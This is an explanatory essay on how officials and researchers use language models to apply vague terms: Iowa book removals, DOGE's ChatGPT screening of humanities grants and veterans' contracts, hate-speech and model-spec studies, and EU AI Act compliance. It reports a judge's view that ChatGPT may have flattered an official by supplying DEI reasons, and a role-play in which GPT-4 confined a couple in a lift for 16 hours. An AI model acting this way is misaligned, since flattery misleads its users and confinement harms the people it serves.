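An Iowa law of May 2023, Senate File 496, requires school library materials to be "age appropriate", which is a vague standard. A further clause, quoted in Education Week (2023), excludes from the term any material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". That clause is closer to a rule, since a reader can usually find out whether a book contains such a scene. It applies to every grade from kindergarten through high school. The Iowa State Education Association's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) objects to it partly because it leaves teachers and librarians no room to decide what suits their pupils.

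The law took effect in July, and schools had received no guidance from the state, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I*. Administrators in the Mason City district did not have time to read every book in their libraries. They listed commonly challenged books and took off the list those challenged for reasons other than sexual content. For each remaining title in the district's collections, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". If the answer was yes, the district would remove the book, administrator Exman explained in Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*. The district removed 19 books, according to Hagy (2023) in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*.

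Exman called age-appropriateness "pretty subjective" and the test for sex acts "more objective". That is a fair description of the law, but the method made the test less objective than it looked. The prompt gave ChatGPT only the book's title, so the answer depended on what the model had learned about the book in training. For a commonly challenged book, that could include much writing by people who wanted it removed. The answer also depended on what ChatGPT counted as a description of a sex act. A novel might mention a rape in half a sentence, or end a scene just before the characters have sex. Even if the law settles such cases, the prompt did not include that guidance.

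One of the removed books was *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's account of high-school football in Texas. Bissinger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that anyone who bans a book might as well read it. Exman told Fox News that ChatGPT did not have the final say, that she would read five or six books herself instead of thousands, and that parents could ask the district to reconsider decisions. Those are real safeguards, but the district reversed its removal of *Friday Night Lights* only after the Inquirer article appeared.

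### How officials screened the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Several associations of scholars and writers sued, along with seven people who had lost grants. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

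In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order also required them to list recipients of money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through four years of awards and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable". Their reading was already broad. American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing, cites a project that was rated "medium" because it discussed white supremacy and Black women's experience of discrimination.

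Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over the review. Both were young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had just created, and neither had worked in government before or had a background in the humanities. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

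For each of the 1,162 grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The whole answer, a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, had to be under 120 characters (about 20 words). Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. According to the plaintiffs' filing, he himself believed that a grant about any particular minority group was DEI, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. If he had put that in the prompt, anyone who saw the prompt could have objected to it. Instead, ChatGPT applied its default reading, and Fox copied the results into the list of grants to cancel.

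The filing's figures show that about 400 grants had no DEI flag from either the staff or ChatGPT, so ChatGPT must have flagged roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants that the staff had cleared, or about two thirds. Part of that gap probably comes from the words "relate at all" in the question put to ChatGPT. The staff had looked for grants that promoted DEI, and Trump's order covered money to provide or advance it. ChatGPT's test was much wider than the order's, because a history of segregation, for example, relates to DEI but is not a DEI programme.

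A "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that the 400 unflagged grants were wasteful unless they matched the administration's priorities, and they spared only about 40 of roughly 1,500 grants. ChatGPT's answers may therefore have changed the recorded reason for a cancellation more often than the outcome. But a "yes" clearly mattered in one way, because DOGE let the NEH's leaders suggest grants to save only if the list didn't mark them as DEI.

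Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that the explanations on the list came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project whose explanation made clear it had no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation and sent out the cancellation notices under his name. The standard notice said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The people who lost their grants learned about ChatGPT's role only after they sued and the judge found the government's first set of documents incomplete. The government then handed over about 3,700 more.

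### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

The ruling and the plaintiffs' filing give many examples of ChatGPT's answers:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI |
|---|---|
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | The event greatly affected Black civil rights |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It shares "underrepresented voices" |
| An anthology of Holocaust stories by Soviet Jewish writers | It highlights "witnessing, memory, and resilience" |
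| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses | It offers insight into Jewish thought |
| Digitising old anatomy books with movable flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |

ChatGPT also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a book about American women in Paris.

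"DEI" is both ambiguous and vague, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues use those words. It can refer to an organisation's policies on recruiting and including people, or to the belief that everyone deserves equal treatment. McMahon quotes a dictionary for each meaning. Fox used the term for any subject that concerns a minority group. None of the six projects in the table is clearly DEI under the first meaning, but the first four are under Fox's. The flap books fit only because of the word "inclusivity", and that project would include more kinds of book, not more kinds of people. The plastics project fits no meaning of the term. ChatGPT just summarised its description and added "#DEI".

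McMahon thinks ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. The prompt's wording is a simpler explanation for many of the answers. "At all" lets even the weakest connection count, and a 20-word answer that must start with yes or no leaves little room to express doubt. Neither explanation accounts very well for the plastics project, which looks like a plain mistake that anyone could have caught within a minute by comparing the description with the answer. Under oath, McDonald agreed that several of ChatGPT's explanations shown to him by the plaintiffs' lawyers did not identify any connection with DEI.

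### Three reasons the cancellations were unlawful

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three separate grounds. The first was that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, who has to consult a council of private citizens before awarding most of them. The government itself had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had nevertheless made the decisions, so the cancellations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers. This ground did not depend on their use of ChatGPT and would have applied even if they had read every application themselves.

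The second ground is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may promote its own message, but it may not favour one viewpoint over another when it funds private speech. McMahon classed NEH projects as private speech, partly because grant holders may copyright their work and the NEH's terms require a notice that the views are not necessarily the agency's. She called the cancellation of grants for their perceived DEI views "a textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination.

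Agencies have some freedom to choose what they fund. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the NEH's sister agency for the arts to consider "general standards of decency", a very vague standard. But Congress had enacted that standard, and the Court warned against using it to penalise particular views. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities, but DOGE's test counted this against a grant.

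The third ground is equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) quotes McMahon's finding that DOGE had used "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" to disqualify grants. According to the plaintiffs, ChatGPT never labelled a grant DEI because it concerned white people, men or heterosexuals, and Fox took no steps to prevent discrimination by race or sex. Leaving DEI undefined made this more likely, because a definition limited to recruitment and training programmes would have given ChatGPT no reason to flag a project for being about Jewish women.

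McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to rescind them. The government appealed on 6 July, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an advocacy group's page about the case, lists the appeal as pending before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. That court had apparently not ruled by early December. It could uphold the result on the ground that DOGE lacked authority, without addressing ChatGPT. It could also accept the government's argument, which McMahon rejected, that disputes over cancelled grants belong in a different court.

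### Whose classification it was

The government argued that the use of ChatGPT weakened the constitutional claims because, if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and Fox had only used the tool to bring out relevant context from the descriptions. SDNY Blog, which covers the court's decisions, quotes McMahon comparing this argument to "The devil made me do it", the excuse of one of comedian Flip Wilson's characters. She saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT, which was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

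DOGE decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant, but Fox never defined DEI, and ChatGPT's output determined which grants had such a connection. Fox defended some of the classifications under oath. He thought ChatGPT was right about the Colfax documentary, for example, because the film focused on a specific race. Since he shared the model's reading in such cases, the government might argue that officials who don't know what a term covers can hardly be hostile to the views it covers, but this would be unconvincing for many of these grants.

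The plastics project is a harder case because it expressed no view about DEI, and perhaps nobody at DOGE thought it did. McMahon relies on a 2016 Supreme Court decision about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. The officer could still sue because the employer's motive was what mattered. But with the plastics project, the mistaken belief may have existed only as a line of ChatGPT's output in a spreadsheet. Under McMahon's reasoning, that line counts as the government's own perception of the grant.

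It seems right to hold officials responsible for a model's classifications whether or not they checked its explanations. If officials who checked none of them could blame the model, agencies would have a reason to look at its answers as little as possible.

The ruling comes from one trial judge, concerns constitutional limits that bind only the government, and involved officials who had neither defined their term nor checked the model's answers. It does not establish that users are legally responsible for everything a model gets wrong. If an agency had written a definition, tried it on sample grants and asked specialists to review the results, it would still be responsible for its decisions, but a few wrong labels would be much weaker evidence that it wanted to suppress a viewpoint.

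### The same undefined term in veterans' contracts

Another DOGE employee also left DEI undefined, but the model he used flagged very few contracts for it. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides medical care and benefits to veterans. A presidential order had given the department 30 days to review all its contracts. According to the code and prompts, which ProPublica obtained, the program used a model to label contracts that the department could cancel as "munchable". The grounds for the label included DEI, services that did not directly support patient care, and work that the department's own staff could do.

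| | Humanities grants | Veterans' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the model read | A short description of the project | The first 10,000 characters of the contract |
| What it had to decide | Whether the text related "at all" to DEI | Whether the contract was "munchable" |
| Grounds for a flag | DEI only | Several, including DEI |
| Flags for DEI | About two thirds (estimate) | Very few |

The difference in the text given to the model probably explains part of the result. A humanities project's description focuses on its subject, which is often a group of people and their history. The model received only about 2,500 words of each contract, and procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages are very unlikely to contain information about DEI. Many of the contracts also had nothing to do with DEI and covered things like internet connections and equipment maintenance.

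The wording matters too, because Fox's question gave ChatGPT only one possible reason to answer yes, while Lavingia's prompt gave the model several, any of which was enough. Nearly every explanation cited direct patient care, and a third included the claim that the department could do the work in-house. A contract for diversity training does not directly support patient care either, so the model could have flagged it without mentioning DEI. The low count is therefore poor evidence that this model read DEI more narrowly than ChatGPT did. The two projects may also have used different models. To separate these causes, someone would have to run each prompt on the other agency's documents.

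Most decisions depended on the phrase "direct patient care", which also caused problems. The prompt explained it in more detail than DEI but still left the model to judge, for instance, which medical equipment was "critical". The model flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also flagged a contract for which it had recorded every detail as "not found". It treated the lack of evidence that the contract supported care as a reason to cancel, assuming that the services were administrative. The contract was in fact for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

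Lavingia and other DOGE staff also revised the prompt as they worked. Lavingia thinks one passage probably dates from a session in which a colleague complained that the program was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification based on a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly. Each revision changed what "munchable" meant in practice, and a team that corrects only for missed contracts will keep broadening the term.

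Lavingia accepts that the program made mistakes and partly blames a lack of time and proper tools. He had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it. His main reply is that he knew other people would vet the list before any final decision. The model also got some contract values badly wrong, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected the values. The department defends its use of AI to examine contracts as "a commonsense precedent".

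### Responsibility before and after the answer

Vetting by people who know the department is an important difference from the NEH, where DOGE overruled the head of the agency. But vetting begins only after someone has chosen a tool, a question and a text to produce the list, and each choice involves a decision about what the law or policy means. Fox replaced "provide or advance" with "relate at all". Lavingia's program judged contracts from their first pages alone. Administrators in Iowa decided that a title was enough to judge a book. A reviewer who sees only the finished list may not know that anyone made these decisions.

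Lavingia published his full prompt, so anyone can find the decisions in it and criticise them, as ProPublica's experts did. Fox's prompt became public only through a lawsuit. Judge Newsom printed his questions about "landscaping" in his opinion. Officials who cancel grants based on a model's answers have a stronger reason than he did to publish their prompts, because the people affected can't challenge a reading they have never seen.

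A reviewer also needs the authority to change a result and enough information to judge it. McDonald knew the agency's work and recognised that some explanations made no sense, but he had no power over the list. Fox and Cavanaugh had that power but had read only short descriptions. Exman could read a book and had the authority to keep it, so her review could have worked well for the books she read. It would not have found a book containing a sex act if the book was missing from the list or ChatGPT had wrongly answered no. Leaving such a book on the shelf also violates the Iowa law.

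Better prompts would have helped in all three cases. The officials could have defined the disputed term, allowed the answer "cannot tell" and asked the model to quote the passage it relied on. They could also have tested the prompt on cases that knowledgeable people had already decided. Fox had 1,162 of those, because NEH staff had rated every grant he gave to ChatGPT "not applicable". The staff could have been wrong about some of them, but ChatGPT's answers differed from theirs on roughly two thirds, which gave Fox good reason to question how it was interpreting DEI.

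## Hate speech and developers' written principles: how far models differ

Nobody put Fox's question about DEI to a second model, so it is unclear how much the result depended on ChatGPT. Two studies have tested other contested terms on several models. In the first, seven systems scored the same sentences for hate speech. In the second, models judged whether the same chatbot answers met a developer's written principles, and the researchers then tried two ways of making the judgments agree.

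### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built their sentences from a template. Each began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most sentences also had one of 70 endings, which ranged from mild hostility to calls for violence. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and they added almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones. The groups included races and religions, but also rich people, homeschooled students and anti-vaxxers, and some were named with slurs.

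Two of the seven systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. A third, Google's Perspective, scores text for toxicity. The other four were general language models, which had to rate each sentence from 1 to 10 and state whether it should be flagged. Their prompt did not define hate speech, because Fasching and Lelkes wanted to observe each model's default reading.

The table shows average scores for the hateful sentences on a scale from 0 to 1:

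| System | All groups | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.797 | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58–0.71 | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.58–0.71 | 0.417 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.588 |

The moderation services' scores measure confidence that a text is prohibited, while the general models' scores rate how extreme it is. A mildly hateful sentence can get a high confidence score, so the 0.943 from Mistral's service does not necessarily conflict with GPT-4o's 0.569. The general models are easier to compare because they all answered the same question. Mistral Large's average was about two points higher than GPT-4o's on the original ten-point scale.

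The systems also differed in the score at which they flagged a sentence. The threshold was about 0.63 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's. Mistral Large and DeepSeek typically flagged at scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Claude and GPT-4o tended to have lower thresholds, close to zero for some slurs. GPT-4o gave lower scores than Mistral Large but also flagged sentences at lower scores. Since a platform acts on the flag, the gap between the two models' average scores probably exaggerates how differently they would treat its users.

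The general models' thresholds also varied by group. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians at around 0.4 and sentences about Asians at around 0.5. Its threshold was above 0.6 for slurs against Black people, but it often refused to score sentences with slurs, so that figure is less reliable.

Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race, and most for those defined by education, class or a specific interest, such as animal rights activists. The gap for "woke people" was 0.526, compared with 0.382 for Christians and 0.19 for the most severe slur against Black people. This may be partly because many definitions of hate speech cover only protected characteristics, which usually include religion but not political outlook. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as attacks on "woke people", which fits such a definition. Mistral's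 service scored the two almost equally, which fits a broader definition, and neither result is a mistake because there is no agreed definition.

The models also differed on the positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03 or less. Mistral's scores seem to reflect the group named, and OpenAI's what the sentence said about it. Sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them scored at least 0.855 with Claude and at most 0.142 with OpenAI's service. People could reasonably disagree about these cases too.

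### What the template leaves out

The template sentences have no speaker, audience or surrounding conversation, and they lack the irony and coded language common in real posts. Every group is paired with every phrase, so the set includes as many sentences telling Lutherans to go back to where they came from as sentences telling immigrants to. The averages therefore cannot show how often the systems would disagree on a platform's real traffic. The hateful sentences all reuse the same 55 phrases, so the evidence is narrower than the number of sentences suggests.

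The study did not include human judgments, so it shows how far the systems differ but not which of them is right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are comparing the results with people's perceptions and plan to compare them with American legal definitions of unprotected speech. Lelkes objects that technology companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard".

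### Giving every model the same definition

General models still disagreed substantially with one another when the prompt included a definition of hate speech. In a side test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, varying the prompts' length, format and definition of hate speech. Each model gave nearly the same answers across all ten prompts, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9.

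Definitions had more influence on less formulaic texts. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested seven mostly small classification systems on four collections of human-labelled texts, including social media posts, with and without each collection's own definition. In the six systems built to choose among fixed answers, adding the definition changed between 2.8 and 28 per cent of decisions. But agreement with the human labels clearly improved in only 8 of 28 comparisons and clearly worsened in another 8.

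They also gave the same definition to two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, which applied it very differently to 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab. Luna flagged 94 per cent of the posts that people had labelled hateful, and 49 per cent of the posts it flagged had that label. For Sol, the figures were 78 and 64 per cent. People had labelled 31 per cent of the posts hateful, which implies that Luna flagged about 59 per cent of all the posts and Sol about 38 per cent. The labels are an imperfect test of which model applied the definition correctly, because the definition was a substitute for one that the collection's creators had not fully documented.

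The same legal definition can push two models in opposite directions. In a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two small models seven definitions of hate speech, one of them based on Croatia's criminal code. Switching from a basic definition to the Croatian one raised the share of harmless sentences that Llama 3 8B flagged from 43 to 47 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the switch lowered that share from 31 to 21 per cent but raised the share of hateful sentences it missed from 5 to 18 per cent.

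Some of Qwen's misses may have been correct under the Croatian provision, which concerns public incitement to violence or hatred. Many insults do not amount to that, but Dragomir kept the original labels for every definition. Both models also often wrongly flagged sentences that quoted an insult to condemn it, even when the definition excluded such cases.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how easily a prompt can override a model's first judgment, using nine older models and several collections of posts labelled for toxicity or hate. When a model's first answer differed from the human label, adding definitions or examples corrected it only 34.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 20.8 per cent when the model had reported more than 90 per cent confidence.

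The models responded to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a narrow definition from another collection, the models flagged fewer posts, and with broad definitions they usually flagged more. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent throughout, so a firm that pasted an outdated definition into its prompt would not notice the mistake from the model's stated confidence.

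### Principles that developers write for their models

Developers face the same problem with the principles they use to train their own models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's long and detailed Model Spec and asked whether various answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues had designed the questions to bring values into conflict, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary ones. But they found that much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles, so even a detailed text leaves room for interpretation.

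In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) treat such principles as a kind of law. They describe a role-play in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. After hearing about a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 kept a couple shut in the lift and still would not let them out after 16 hours. The rule does not mention imprisonment, so GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether that counted as a harm and how to weigh it against the virus. In a legal system, an agency could clarify the rule or a higher court could correct the reading, but the researchers argue that developers' training methods have no comparable safeguards.

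To measure the problem, they adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had published for Claude and took 5,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judged whether the chatbot's answer complied with a principle, yes or no. The measure of disagreement is entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of judges who gave verdict $y$. Entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. With an even number of judges, an equal split gives the maximum entropy of 1.

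In a first test on 1,000 of the conversations, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the cases for 20 of the 56 principles. The judges were unanimous least often, in only 6 per cent of cases, on a requirement that the answer "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most everyday questions have nothing to do with equality, so the judges probably differed over whether an answer that never mentions it complies. Adapting the principles may also have contributed to the disagreement, because Anthropic's originals asked a model to choose the better of two answers, whereas the new versions set a requirement for a single answer.

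### Prescribing an interpretive method

The first remedy is to keep the principle unchanged and tell every judge how to read it. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on methods that American judges use. "Narrow" tells the model to read as a textualist would, applying the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. "Broad" tells it to serve the principle's purpose even if that means departing from the text. Other instructions are more specific, such as to treat a list as complete or to give every word some effect.

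They tested the instructions on the five principles with the most disagreement. The table shows average entropy among the five models:

| The answer must… | No method | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
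| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The most effective method varied by principle and reduced entropy by between a quarter and a third. The instruction to give every word some effect worked best on average, lowering entropy from 0.67 to 0.52 across the five principles. Some methods slightly increased entropy. On the principle about humanity's benefit, most methods created more disagreement in cases where the judges had been unanimous than they removed elsewhere. The methods would probably reduce entropy less on other principles, because He and colleagues chose these five for how much the judges disagreed without a method.

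Lower entropy does not show which verdict the models moved towards. For the principle about assumptions, both Narrow and Broad increased agreement among the models, although the two methods can require opposite verdicts. Both also often reversed the verdict a model had given without instructions. Two firms could therefore each make their models more consistent and still reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

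Leaving out the method also tends to favor one reading. With no instruction, all five models tended to give the Broad verdict where Narrow and Broad led to different ones, though the tendency varied by principle. A prescribed method, like a checklist, at least puts the choice in writing.

### Rewriting the principle until readers agree

The second remedy changes the text. He et al. had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each of the 12 methods in turn to simulate 12 readers, then selected the five principles on which those readers disagreed most.

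In the simpler version, a smaller model received a principle and three conversations that had divided the readers. It wrote ten alternatives, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy on a set of test conversations. The program repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01. In the other version, He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with 80 per cent of the reward based on agreement among the readers and the rest on similarity to the original wording.

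Seven people then judged whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning. The next table gives the rewrites with the lowest entropy among those that most of the seven accepted, with the principles slightly shortened:

| Original | Rewrite | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
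| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include no content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

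Entropy fell by 72 to 95 per cent, far more than with a prescribed method. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the first experiment measured disagreement among five models and this one measured how much a single model's answers varied across 12 prompts. A rewrite that makes Qwen's answers consistent may still leave Qwen and Llama disagreeing with each other.

Some rewrites also seem to weaken the principle. The rewrite of the first principle makes it easier for readers to agree, but it changes a duty to oppose torture into a duty not to support it. A strict reader could find that a soup recipe fails the original version because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe clearly passes the rewrite. Likewise, "minimise" requires the lowest possible risk, much as Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while any improvement satisfies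 "reduce".

For example, the simpler procedure rewrote the principle on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" in every answer. Readers would nearly always agree that an answer fails this test, because a song is easy to check for and almost every answer lacks one. The seven people overwhelmingly rejected this rewrite. A majority accepted only one of the simpler procedure's five rewrites, but accepted all five from a model that was trained on all the principles together and rewarded partly for similarity to the original. A rewrite can still change the meaning greatly while keeping similar wording, and He and colleagues accept that greater consistency does not guarantee the meaning the principle's author intended.

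### Who has chosen the reading

When models agree on what a principle means, people can predict how it will apply to them, and two people in the same position get the same result. A developer that trains a model on other models' verdicts also gets less contradictory feedback. He et al. add that ambiguity is riskier where nobody can appeal, which is a good reason to settle on an interpretation before a model applies it thousands of times.

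How far a firm may decide what a text means depends on whether the text is its own. Anthropic has authority over its own principles, so it can decide that not condoning torture is enough, and people can criticise the new wording if Anthropic publishes it. A company that must comply with the EU AI Act has no such authority over Article 15. If it applied the rewriting procedure to "an appropriate level of robustness", the version that produced the most agreement among readers might well be "the documentation must report a robustness test". Every model could apply that consistently, and the job-application software would pass whether the test showed that it ranked 86 or 50 per cent of misspelt applications correctly.

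Telling a model which method to use doesn't change the statute, but the choice of method can decide the case. The US Supreme Court's textualism is close to the Narrow method, while the Court of Justice of the European Union also gives weight to a law's purpose. A company that told its models to read Article 15 narrowly might get more consistent answers, but ones further from what the Court of Justice would decide. It could also try all 12 methods and keep the one under which its product passed.

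Disagreement between models is also useful information, and both remedies tend to remove it. Zhang and colleagues used it to find defects in OpenAI's Model Spec. The five OpenAI models they tested all broke the Spec on 9.7 per cent of the questions they answered most differently, compared with 0.7 per cent of those they answered similarly. Many of those cases involved principles that contradicted each other or were unclear. A compliance department could likewise give a file to several models without prescribing a method, and send it to a lawyer if their verdicts differ. The ten models that judged the EU AI Act files disagreed enough for this to catch some doubtful cases, though it would miss any in which all the models shared a questionable reading.

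## How a model's default reading becomes the working standard of compliance

A reading of a law can come into general use before a court or regulator approves it. There are early signs of this on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched what users had published there up to September 2026. They found that 1,394 of more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages where owners describe their uploads, mentioned the EU AI Act. About four in five of those cards claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, typically in a sentence or a short paragraph. These passages dealt more with who had to comply than with how anyone had done so.

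In nine cards, the owner argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply to the model. One owner wrote that a model was not a "general-purpose AI model" because the Act's threshold was 10²³ FLOPs (arithmetic operations used in training). But the Act's definition contains no compute figure. The number comes from European Commission guidelines, which are not legally binding and give it only as an indication. The owner had turned a vague standard into a rule and attributed that rule to the legislature. Even if the conclusion was right, it removed only the duties for general-purpose models. Other duties could still apply, depending on how people used the model.

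Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not examine whether owners had asked a language model for help, so their study shows how people read the Act, not how models do. For a model's default reading to become the standard in use, many firms would have to ask the same few models and draft their documents to fit those models' readings. Reviewers would have to rely on similar models, and courts or regulators would have to accept the result as normal practice. There is some evidence for each step, but researchers have studied only the last one at length, and in a different field of law.

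### From many firms to one reading

Firms have begun to automate compliance work. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, and notes that many vendors sell tools for regulatory compliance. On Hugging Face, 75 of the 171 apps whose cards mention the AI Act are meant to support compliance with it, for example by classifying a system's risk. This evidence doesn't show how many firms rely on each model. Tao and colleagues found AI in only two of the 12 public compliance checkers they examined, so the use of AI in compliance work may be less common than vendors suggest.

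Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear a "monoculture" in which different systems all interpret a vague term the same way. They argue that few companies can afford to develop large models, and that many products run on the same ones. The evidence on vague legal terms is mixed. When ten models judged the same AI Act files, the most and least lenient differed by almost a full point on a five-point scale, and moderation systems differed widely on hate speech. For now, firms that use the same model are therefore more likely to share a reading than firms that use different ones.

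A single platform could also spread one reading of the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face automatically check whether a repository needs documentation under the Act and whether it already has it, much as GitHub warns programmers about insecure components. A language model might then help add any missing information. This would help owners who know little about the Act. But Hugging Face hosts more than five million public repositories, so the checker's reading would reach far more people than any law firm's advice.

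Tools for drafting documents to satisfy a model also exist. One project on Hugging Face has an AI agent act as an auditor and review the documentation of other models. A firm with such a tool can revise its file until the tool approves it, or may get approval by resubmitting the same file. If a model passes a borderline file in one run out of five and the runs are independent, a firm that submits the file five times has a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). It can then keep that answer and delete the others. Marino and colleagues foresaw that developers might write for the model in this way, but it is conjecture that firms already do so.

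Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that governments are also piloting language-model tools that interpret regulations and give people tailored guidance. Austria's telecommunications regulator runs a chatbot of this kind for the AI Act, and American officials have used models to screen grants and contracts. None of these examples involves an auditor checking a company's compliance file, so the use of models for that purpose is also conjecture.

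Official guidance can mislead even without a language model. The American tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, an older system, asks yes/no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky showing that these questions force unusual cases into prepared categories. A taxpayer may rely on the tool's answer and learn only later that the courts disagree.

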